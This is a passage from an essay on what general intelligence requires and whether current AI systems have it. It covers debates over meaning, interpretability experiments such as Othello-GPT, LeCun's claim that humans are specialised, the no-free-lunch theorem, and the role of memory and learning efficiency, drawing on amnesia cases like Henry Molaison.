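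The octopus could hardly be expected to pass the bear test, because it had only two people's messages to learn from. An LLM has read a great deal about bears and sticks, so sensible advice from one would not show whether it knew what the words referred to. If Bender and Koller are right about meaning, an LLM could give perfect advice about bears without meaning anything by it, and the test could not decide the matter. The section on bodies covers whether words need a connection to the world through a body.

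Some failures that look like a lack of meaning may just come from missing information. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog Leiter Reports, mentions a finding by law professors that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that LLMs train on written decisions, while judges often have decisive reasons that they never write down. A person who had read only the decisions would presumably have the same trouble.

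Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, makes a more sweeping argument about meaning in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). He says that a person who adds two numbers is definitely adding, but that no physical fact about a calculator settles whether it is adding. Its workings fit just as well with "quaddition", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If the calculator shows 125 for 68 + 57, we can say either that it added correctly or that it malfunctioned while quadding. Feser concludes that a machine adds only in the sense that people interpret it as adding, so no computer can literally think.

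Feser's argument does not depend on the failures of LLMs, so it passes the derivation test. But it applies to brains as much as to calculators, and he accepts this, concluding that human thought is partly immaterial. Someone who thinks that brains do all our thinking has to reject one of his premises, perhaps by denying that human thought is as definite as he believes. No benchmark or experiment on LLMs could help settle whether he is right, since his argument would exclude every possible computer.

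**Consciousness**, in the sense of having experiences, is a separate question. Block considers a robot that imitates a person by working out, from a description of her psychology, what she would do. He doubts that this process is thinking, and says it is "still less obvious" that the robot has experiences or emotions. He treats these as two doubts, and an argument for one need not support the other. The tape machine example counts against equating intelligence with behaviour, but it does not show that thought requires experience. To make consciousness a requirement for AGI, one would have to show that an unconscious system could not think. Asking the system whether it is conscious won't help, because developers have trained LLMs to say that they are not, as a commenter at Leiter Reports points out.

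### A list of 23 requirements

Few critics say exactly which inner properties they require. Subhomoy Bakshi does in *What General Intelligence Requires*, a preprint from July 2026. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. He then asks what structure a system needs for this capacity.

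His most important rule is a necessity criterion. A property stays on the list only if a system without it would fall short of the definition in some substantial class of domains. It must also be distinct from the other properties, operate at its own level of description, and have support from at least two independent research traditions. Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He began with 30 candidates and ended with 23:

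| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Concepts rather than surface patterns; selective attention; causal reasoning; curiosity |
| Identity | A continuous identity; a model of oneself; stable meanings |
| Learning and knowledge | Reasoning through narrative; correcting one's own errors; reinterpreting old knowledge in light of new; passing on culture |
| Social systems | Social intelligence; structured disagreement |
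| Institutions | Taking part in institutions; interpretation; shared meaning and oversight |
| Economics and evolution | A history of natural selection; handling other agents' incentives |
| Human foundations | A body; emotion; goals of one's own |
| Environment | Symbols connected to the world; planning over decades |

He examines only six in depth: symbols connected to the world, causal reasoning, a body, passing on culture, taking part in institutions, and handling incentives. He presents the other 17 as candidates that need more evidence.

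The necessity criterion is the right test, but many of the entries do not obviously meet it. Natural selection made human minds robust, which makes it at most an enabling condition. An exact copy of a person, assembled yesterday, would have no evolutionary history and could learn just as well. Bakshi contrasts a system that has a continuous identity with one that somebody can copy or reset, but a system that can be copied could still learn to cook. A hermit who takes no part in any institution is still generally intelligent. Bakshi could reply that the hermit grew up among people and their institutions, but that again describes how the hermit acquired intelligence.

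The case for requiring causal reasoning is stronger, because this requirement does follow from his definition. A system that could not tell the causes of an outcome from mere signs of it would choose the wrong actions whenever a sign was not also a cause, including in nearly every experiment. But causal reasoning is an ability, so the competence view can include it without requiring a particular process to produce it.

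Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence and says that the necessity criterion separates its essential features from accidental ones. But applying the criterion requires showing that a feature is necessary, and comparing people can't show this for bodies, emotions or an evolutionary history, because everyone has them. That requires either an argument from the definition or evidence from other systems. Bakshi admits that his case for necessity is stronger for causal reasoning and for connecting symbols to the world than for a body or social intelligence.

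Machines can provide useful evidence whether or not they are intelligent. If a machine that lacks a body does well at mathematics, then mathematics does not require a body. Bakshi's predictions about AI models test a different claim, that progress on one requirement does not bring progress on the others. One prediction would fail if scores for grounding and causal reasoning correlated above 0.7 across at least ten leading model families. But the correlation, whether high or low, would not show whether either property is necessary.

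Bakshi also cites the ARC-AGI benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first in December 2024, but reasoning models then scored no more than about 20% on the second. He takes this as evidence that gains do not transfer. However, Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3, the next benchmark in the series, suggest that a low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of a permanent gap.

### Looking inside the models

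Researchers with access to an LLM's weights can inspect them in a way that they cannot inspect a stranger's brain. They can therefore test the claim that a system that learns to predict sequences picks up only surface patterns and no model of the world behind them.

The classic experiment is Othello-GPT, by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023). They trained a small network of the same type as an LLM on 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. The team also tested training without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The network still predicted legal moves in those games, so it had not simply memorised the training games.

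The team then trained a second, smaller program to read the position on the board from the first network's internal activity. It got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% when it read from an untrained network. Finally, the team altered the first network's internal activity to represent a different position, and the predicted moves changed to suit it. This last step matters most because it shows that the network used its record of the board to choose moves.

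This refutes the claim that learning to predict sequences can never produce a model of what underlies them. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, whose subject matter is far messier than Othello. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026), a paper on marketing, accepts that LLMs can develop such representations but argues that they remain entangled with knowledge of language and do not readily support causal reasoning.

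In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always gave valid directions, but the street map the team reconstructed from those directions contained streets that do not exist. When the team closed 1% of the real streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a taxi driver who knew the city would have driven around the closures.

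Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), whom Bakshi also cites, found a similar mismatch in full-sized LLMs. Seven models, none newer than early 2025, correctly defined concepts such as rhyme schemes about 94% of the time, but failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit examples of a concept they had just defined correctly. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme. People who can explain a rhyme scheme rarely make this mistake, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a person.

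Critics often say of such failures that LLMs can interpolate (fill in between the examples they have seen) but not extrapolate beyond them. A commenter at Leiter Reports who reviews research on the inner workings of LLMs thinks this distinction is no longer useful, because inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost any new one lies outside the earlier examples and handling it counts as extrapolation. He considers it more useful to ask which procedures a model carries out internally, and to check the answer by altering them, as Li's team did.

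The taxi experiment shows why a competence theorist should care about the inner process too. The flaws in the network's map went unnoticed on ordinary routes but became obvious as soon as streets closed. Someone who inspected the map could have predicted this failure, so the inner process is valuable evidence of how a system will perform in unfamiliar conditions. But the failure itself was one of performance. If a network handled every closure as well as an experienced driver, an odd internal map would not show that it lacked intelligence, unless the network turned out to be something like Block's tape.

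## The view that general intelligence is not one property

The accounts so far disagree about what general intelligence is, but they all treat it as one property. Some researchers and philosophers deny that it is. Some of them say that nothing is general, not even a human being. Others say that a system is general only relative to a chosen set of tasks, or that "human-level intelligence" is a name for many loosely connected abilities. On any of these views, there is no single correct list of requirements for AGI.

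### LeCun's case that humans are specialised

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His favourite evidence is that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess, which he says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, would be impossible if human intelligence were general. Evolution prepared people to survive in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers.

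LeCun and three co-authors develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They object that people define "general" by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the best example. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

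Generality is about breadth, though, and the chess example only shows depth, since the gadget beats its owner at chess and can do nothing else. "General" also doesn't normally mean "universal", since a general store doesn't stock everything. LeCun's argument works against the claim that humans can do every possible task, but Chen and colleagues explicitly do not require a general intelligence to do so.

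Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and that doesn't make it a good learner.

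Hassabis was more convincing when he pointed out that humans invented chess and jumbo jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. If people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for, as LeCun and his co-authors say, that range must be wide, since it includes designing jumbo jets.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, this is the result that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

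A small case shows why. A cook tastes one of two pots of soup, pot A, and has to guess whether pot B is salted. There are four possible situations and only four fixed rules for guessing:

| Pot A, pot B | Same as A | Opposite of A | Always "salted" | Always "unsalted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted, salted | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Salted, unsalted | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Unsalted, salted | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
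| Unsalted, unsalted | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right in exactly two of the four situations, so tasting pot A does not help on average.

Larger cases work the same way. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

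David Wolpert, who published some of the first versions of the No Free Lunch theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so choosing the method that did worst in trials would be no worse than choosing the one that did best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he adds that it is difficult to produce actual problems on which choosing the worst method wins, although the theorem implies that there must be "as many" of them, weighted by performance, as problems on which choosing the best method wins.

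These averages count every situation as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all four situations are equally likely, the chance that pot B is salted is 50% whatever the cook finds in pot A. In a real kitchen, the same person probably seasoned both. Suppose the two situations in which the pots match have a probability of 40% each, and the other two 10% each. Then "same as A" is right 80% of the time, "opposite of A" 20%, and the other two rules 50%. The actual world is full of such regularities, so the theorem does not show that general intelligence is impossible there.

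The theorem does show that every learner has to assume something. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), we can justify a learning method relative to a chosen model of the situation, but we can't justify any model absolutely. For example, a cook who expects all the pots of soup to match will do badly in a hospital kitchen that always makes one without salt. So every system's generality has limits, but the theorem doesn't establish how narrow they are.

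Goldfeder and his co-authors also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned from scratch, but some skills transfer between tasks. Someone who has learned to read, for example, can read both recipes and contracts. The researchers accept that tasks with a shared structure can help one another, but they cite evidence that learning several tasks together can make a system worse at each. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the system, and no theorem determines it in advance.

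### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal. They argue that a definition must be consistent, set an achievable goal and provide a way to measure progress, and that none of the popular definitions they examine does all three. For example, they reject Hendrycks's standard of a well-educated adult as inconsistent because human cognition isn't general. That objection is mostly to the name. LeCun himself tells Manyika that machines will one day match humans in all domains and that he objects only to the word "general". Calling the goal "human-level AI" would answer the objection but leave open what human-level AI requires.

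They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

This proposal is broad for one that rejects generality. A system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would satisfy most definitions of AGI once it had learned. Learning speed, the proposed measure, also doesn't quite fit the definition, because a system might quickly reach a mediocre level and then stop improving. The speed also depends on which tasks we time. Tasks outside the human range count only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and his co-authors deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions, so the choice of tasks is still open, which was also a problem for the competence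 and adaptation views.

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. It cites AlphaFold, which became so good at predicting protein structures because its makers built it for that one purpose. This may be sound engineering advice, but it doesn't show that a single system couldn't do both jobs. The paper also suggests combining specialists into larger systems. If such a combination could handle most of what people do, it would be general even though none of its parts was.

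### General relative to what?

A critic who calls a cook versatile has some range of dishes in mind. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" is similarly incomplete, and has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies:

- a family of tasks;
- a distribution, which gives the probability of each task coming up;
- a way of scoring performance;
- a budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools.

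Rebecca Johnson asked for much the same information when Brockman called Astra "generally smarter than humans".

Majumdar still has a list of requirements, but he makes each one relative to these four choices. His AGI must be competent at most of the tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills and withstand small disturbances. It must also pursue goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints. He includes these last four because people often treat them as part of what the term means, but he doesn't derive them from anything. Because access to tools must raise the system's average score by some fixed amount, a system that already had full marks without tools would, oddly, not be an AGI.

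His central theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. By this method, a chess program meets the requirement of breadth if chess is the only task, although the term AGI was meant to exclude such programs. The proof doesn't show that a system could be an AGI under one varied and realistic mix of tasks but not under another.

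Majumdar also overstates his case when he claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, because his breadth requirement tolerates some failures. If an AGI may fail at 5% of its tasks and a system currently fails at 1%, a change to less than 4% of the mix can't push the system over the limit, even if it fails at every new task.

He also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. A similar limit applies to almost any interesting question about what programs do, but people still test particular programs successfully.

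His basic point holds despite these problems, since a claim of generality needs a range of tasks. But he allows a speaker to name a class of distributions instead of a single one. Someone could claim, for example, that a system is competent under every mix of tasks an office worker is likely to meet. That would be a strong claim, and definite enough to test.

### A tangle of abilities

In *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, the philosopher P. D. Magnus criticises the question in the *Nature* comment, whether AI already has human-level intelligence. He sees human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities" that are related but not one thing, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He thinks people are tempted to look for a single thing because they have a single word for it, as they were throughout the history of intelligence testing. Unlike LeCun,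 he does not say that human abilities are narrow.

Psychology gives him some support, because Thomson was not alone in explaining *g* without a single underlying ability. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus describes a model that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, in which separate mental processes help one another develop. A cook who learns to control heat will get better at sauces and at steak, and she may learn about timing from both. Her skills would improve together even without a general talent for cooking.

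The same essay uses the Mohs scale of mineral hardness to show that a ranking doesn't necessarily measure an amount. Topaz, corundum and diamond are consecutive steps on the scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Similarly, an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. If intelligence has no unit, Mark Chen's statement that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI is hard to interpret.

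General intelligence can be a useful concept even if it is not one property. Cooking also combines many skills, such as knife work, timing and seasoning, and people still agree that some of their friends can cook. If general intelligence is like that, it need not require any single ability, and a system could qualify by having enough of the relevant abilities. A deaf adult would then easily qualify, as they should. Magnus's "yes in a sense" fits an uneven system like Fable, but the answer for a pocket calculator is no.

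### How much a vague boundary matters

As Chen and colleagues argued, people can recognise clear cases without an exact threshold. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares approaching AGI to driving towards the Bay Area. A driver who is still hundreds of miles away doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins until she gets near it.

We can plan for AGI without an exact definition while it is far off, but a rough one is less helpful now that, by many accounts, AGI is close. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, told an audience that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, according to The Decoder. He now thinks that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs, details that hardly mattered to him when AGI was further away.

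The comparison also makes progress toward general intelligence look simpler than it is. A driver who has reached Reno is far enough north for San Francisco but much too far east. AI abilities are similarly uneven, so two people can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence.

### Requirements as choices of purpose

If general intelligence is not one property, "does an AGI need a body?" has no answer until someone says what the label is for. Each of the disputed demands makes sense for some purposes and not for others:

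| Demand | A purpose that supports it | A purpose that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Filling a job for a year | Answering separate questions |
| Efficient learning | Working where examples are scarce | Working where records are plentiful |
| Reliability | Running equipment unattended | Suggesting ideas for a person to check |
| Economic value | Forecasting effects on wages | Studying how minds work |
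| A body | Doing housework | Proving theorems |
| Goals of its own | Choosing which problems to work on | Carrying out instructions |
| The right inner process | Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions | Grading finished work |

People can still choose a criterion that doesn't suit their purpose. The coffee test doesn't help someone forecast the effect of AI on accountants, even if it seems a natural test of general intelligence. Carnap had already proposed judging a concept partly by what people can do with it, a standard he called fruitfulness. Stating the purpose also makes the substitution test easier to apply, because it specifies what a substitute has to do. A scratchpad may be enough for a system that answers separate questions, but not for one that has to learn a trade.

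People may choose the purpose to get the verdict they want, as when a company picks the work its model does best or a critic picks the work it does worst. A purpose deserves more trust if the person proposing it stated it before seeing the model's results. Some abilities are useful for so many purposes that the choice hardly matters. Learning from new information is the most plausible example, since it helps with housework, accounting and mathematics.

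## Memory

On any plausible account, general intelligence requires some memory, since learning is useless without it. But people who say that an AGI must have memory usually require more than this, and they mean different things by the word.

### Five things called memory

| Kind of memory | Example | Do current LLM systems have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding material in mind during a task | Keeping a client's conditions in view while drafting a contract | Yes, in the context window |
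| Recalling earlier learning | Knowing that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | Yes, from the weights, but they also invent facts |
| Keeping notes outside the model | A saved list of the client's preferences | Yes, if the harness provides for it |
| Retaining new facts across sessions | Knowing on Friday what the client said on Tuesday | Only through notes or reloaded text |
| Gaining new skills through lasting change | Getting better at the client's accounts over a year | Only if someone trains the model further |

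In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for working memory for text, but only a quarter of the marks for images and none for sounds. It recalled many facts quickly but got no marks for avoiding invented ones. Earning those marks required an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions, without a search tool.

The AGI debate about memory mostly concerns facts and skills that outlast a session. An LLM's weights don't change during use, so it starts every session in the same state unless the harness gives it notes or old transcripts to read. Researchers in continual learning are trying to build systems that keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after their initial training.

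### A worker who never improves

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, Dwarkesh Patel makes a strong case for requiring continual learning. He had spent more than 100 hours building LLM tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. These tasks were short, self-contained and entirely in text, so they should have suited the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that with an LLM "you're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box", whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

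Patel thinks that users have to teach LLMs much as if they were teaching the saxophone to students who each get only one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting.

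He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. The models could do many parts of a job, but they couldn't build up the experience that makes an employee useful.

As an argument about work, this passes the derivation test, because employers expected new staff to improve long before LLMs existed. It is less clear that a general intelligence has to be a good employee. Patel separates the two, writing that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence. In the same essay, he says a model that turns a vague request into a working application runs on "baby general intelligence".

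Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is an unusual use of the word "intelligence", since people often count fast learning on the job as part of it. If the word covers such learning, as in Greenblatt's usage, Patel has found a gap in the models' intelligence. Otherwise, he has shown that an intelligent system can still be a poor employee.

Greenblatt also thinks the gap is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could do something similar. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both are improving. He suspects that some ordinary further training would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks if a company offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

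Forecasts for continual learning differ by several years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could spend six months on the job and understand his channel as well as a human editor would. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He expected gradual progress, with developers retraining a model on its recent work every week and then every day.

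In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress but thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero

Long-term memory storage makes up 10% of the Hendrycks score. Linking new pieces of information, such as a face and a name, is worth 4%, remembering the gist of stories, films and conversations 3%, and exact recall 3%. In one test, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In another, a user asks it to always use the Oxford comma, and the evaluators check a week later whether it still does so without a reminder. The system may also have to learn a made-up cipher by name and use it two days later.

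Each test takes place in a new session, with external tools switched off. These rules almost guaranteed GPT-5's score of zero, because a model with fixed weights and no external storage cannot carry anything from one session to the next. A far more capable model with the same limits would also score zero, however good it was at keeping and using notes. The score therefore reflects how GPT-5 is built. The same reasoning applies to Astra.

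The rules exclude external tools such as internet search, but it is also unclear whether notes that a product keeps automatically count as one. If such notes were allowed, a system could easily pass the tests on phone numbers and the Oxford comma. It would have more trouble with the test of naming a person from a voice heard two days earlier, because written notes are a poor record of a voice.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. This may be a good design, but as a requirement it would fail the substitution test if another kind of store worked equally well.

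### What amnesia shows

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the missing memory to amnesia. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison's seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Researchers called him H.M. and studied him for decades.

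*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes an examination of Molaison in April 1955. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had been talking to a doctor just before he came into the room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. His memory score was 67, far below average, but his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. Extensive tests showed no problem with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, and Scoville and Milner concluded that his general intelligence was unimpaired. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that his IQ was 116 at the age of 44 and still 112 in his early seventies.

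Another of their patients, a doctor with an IQ of 122, had been in hospital for six weeks but believed he had arrived the night before. At the examiner's request, he drew a dog and an elephant. Half an hour later, he did not recognise the drawings as his own.

By the equal-treatment test, these cases count heavily against making the retention of new facts a constitutive requirement. Molaison could converse, reason and do arithmetic, and it would be very strange to say that he had no general intelligence. An IQ test takes a single sitting and so cannot detect what he had lost, but the equal-treatment test depends on how people would judge him, not on his score.

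Molaison had learned normally for most of his life before the operation, so children who lose the same ability are a harder test. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The damage occurred at birth in one patient, by the age of four in another and at nine in the third. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low-average to average range.

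Psychologists call memory for events episodic and memory for facts and word meanings semantic. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) discusses a man called Jon, who suffered severe brain damage as a newborn. He has had difficulty remembering past events all his life, but can still form general knowledge from them. So a child can acquire general intelligence with very little memory for events.

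The children's learning was not entirely normal, however. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reviews laboratory studies in which people with this kind of amnesia learned facts more slowly than others and had more trouble applying them in new contexts, though they did much better with extra repetition. Adults with amnesia often do worse. In one study, researchers tried to teach Molaison eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy volunteers needed about seven rounds, but he had learned none of the words after 20, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. He did later learn a little about people who had become famous since his operation.

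This review points to the best defense of a memory requirement, which is that people with amnesia can still learn in other ways. In one experiment, four adults with amnesia described abstract shapes to a friend or relative, who had to put matching cards in the same order. The patients invented names such as "siesta man" and needed fewer words each time, improving as fast as healthy people. They still retained some of this learning six months later. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that Molaison, too, could learn movements and form a mental map of his house. An LLM with fixed weights and no notes keeps nothing from a session. The evidence from amnesia shows that general intelligence can survive a severe loss of the ability to learn, but not that it could survive a total loss.

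We can only imagine someone losing all ability to form lasting memories. Suppose a woman's brain returns every night to the state it was in on one particular morning. During the day she can cook, argue about politics and work out the rules of a new game, but by the next morning she remembers none of it. Most people would probably call this a terrible disability and still think of her as intelligent. An LLM's sessions are much like her days, in that nothing learned in one carries over to the next.

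She would need somebody to look after her. Children with early amnesia often lose their belongings and can get lost in familiar places. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that they cannot become as independent as their peers and rely heavily on relatives and teachers. This supports Patel's point about employment, although Scoville and Milner describe a woman with milder memory loss who earned her living as a domestic worker.

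Someone can be intelligent and still depend on carers, as Stephen Hawking did. But the carers of someone with amnesia do some of the patient's remembering as well as the physical work. If a machine needs people to keep track of its work in the same way, we should not credit the machine with what they remember.

### When notes can replace memory

Written notes can serve as memory if the information can be put into words and the system finds the note when it is needed and can act on it. A shopping list, an address or a preference for the Oxford comma meets all three conditions.

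Finding the right note is harder when nothing in the task suggests looking for it. An accountant who remembers that a client always forgets a particular invoice will notice when it is missing. A system with the same fact stored in a file will find it only if it searches, and it has no reason to search when the accounts look complete.

Summaries can also leave out what matters. Some coding tools summarize a long session so that the work can continue. Patel found that Anthropic's Claude Code would then sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary did not include the reason for it. A longer summary would have prevented this, but whoever writes it has to guess which reasons will matter later.

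A model could avoid guessing by keeping everything in its context window. If a token is three quarters of a word, and an employee reads and hears 40,000 words in a working day, Astra's window of about 1.05 million tokens would hold roughly 20 working days of those words. Patel's imaginary video editor learned on the job for six months, and most of what an editor learns from is not text. Hendrycks and colleagues add that very long inputs can overload a model's attention.

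Skills are the hardest case because practice improves more than what a person can put into words. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) argue in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that a physical skill needs both knowledge of what to do and precision, which they call acuity. (John Krakauer is a neurologist, not the Krakauer who studied the general factor in AI models.) Molaison practised drawing while he could see his hand only in a mirror. His precision improved over three days, but someone had to tell him each time what the task was. An LLM with notes has the opposite limitation, since it can store instructions for next time but practice doesn't change its weights.

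Patel's saxophone comparison is unfair to LLMs in one respect. His students have never played, whereas an LLM already has a great deal of skill in its weights before it reads any notes. It is more like a professional saxophonist who forgets every concert and may need only a written reminder that she rushed the second chorus.

Patel's experience suggests the same. When he wrote an essay with an LLM, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a few paragraphs. The model lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. If he saved the rewritten paragraphs and gave them to the model the next time, it would probably recover much of that understanding. Notes are therefore a good substitute when a job calls for variations on what a model can already do, but a poor one when it calls for a new skill.

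### The model or the whole system?

Whether Astra remembers last week's client depends on what "Astra" includes. The weights contain nothing about the client. A harness that stores notes may supply that information, just as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on how much of its reasoning the harness retained. If we also include the staff who train the next version, the system can acquire new skills, but it then includes people, who already have general intelligence.

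It seems fair to count the harness as long as the model decides what to write down and when to read it, just as a person who keeps a diary gets credit for using it well. If a human has to choose and correct the notes, the model should get less of the credit. A claim about AGI then applies only to the tested combination of model and harness, so evidence that Astra can manage a long project with its notes is not evidence that it could do so without them.

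### What each account requires

The accounts of general intelligence differ about which kinds of memory are constitutive requirements:

| Account | Memory that it requires | Could notes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence | Holding material in mind, recalling knowledge, and keeping new information for as long as the tasks last | Yes, if the results are as good |
| Ability to adapt | Keeping enough experience to do better later in the same task or environment | Usually, if the system can use them in time |
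| Human cognitive profile | Working memory, recall and lasting storage of new information | Not if they count as an external tool, on the Hendrycks version |
| Right inner process | No particular kind, unless learning is part of the process | Depends on the process |
| No single property | Whatever the chosen purpose needs | Depends on the purpose |

The competence view requires more memory than its supporters usually mention. People's cognitive tasks include learning a language and running a project for a year, and a system that lost everything at the end of each session would fail at these. How much that matters depends on how many tasks a system can fail and still count as doing "almost all" of them. The profile view requires lasting storage whatever the tasks are. Molaison could hardly have scored more than 90% on the Hendrycks scale, and this is a reason to doubt that the scale measures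 what a general intelligence must have.

On most of these accounts, changing the weights during use is not part of what general intelligence is. Lasting change of some kind is an enabling condition on all of them, because a system has to get its abilities from somewhere. Molaison acquired most of his before the operation, and an LLM acquires its abilities in training. Even this condition is weaker than it looks, since the children with early amnesia learned to read and went to school with hardly any memory of the days when they did so.

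## Learning efficiency

Some people with amnesia can still learn facts, but more slowly than others. Critics of LLMs often say that general intelligence requires learning efficiently, but they may have any of three quantities in mind:

| Kind of efficiency | What it counts | For a cook | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data used to build up general ability | Years of apprenticeship | Trillions of words of text |
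| Task learning | Examples or attempts needed for a new task | Failed attempts at an unfamiliar dish | Moves needed to work out an unfamiliar game |
| Running | Computation, energy or money per task | Wages and gas for one dinner | The price of one answer |

A system can need little training and still not be general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small neural network that took just over four hours on a single chip to train from scratch and answer its test puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. By the company's own figures, the network solved about 76% of them, after far less training than an LLM needs. But its designers built it around such grids, and it solved only about 17% of the puzzles in a harder set.

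LLMs need an enormous amount of text for training, but once trained, they can often pick up a new task from a description or a few examples.

### The chess master

François Chollet's formula makes efficiency the core of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Chen and colleagues reject this requirement in a passage that a commenter at Daily Nous quotes. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who reached it in one year.

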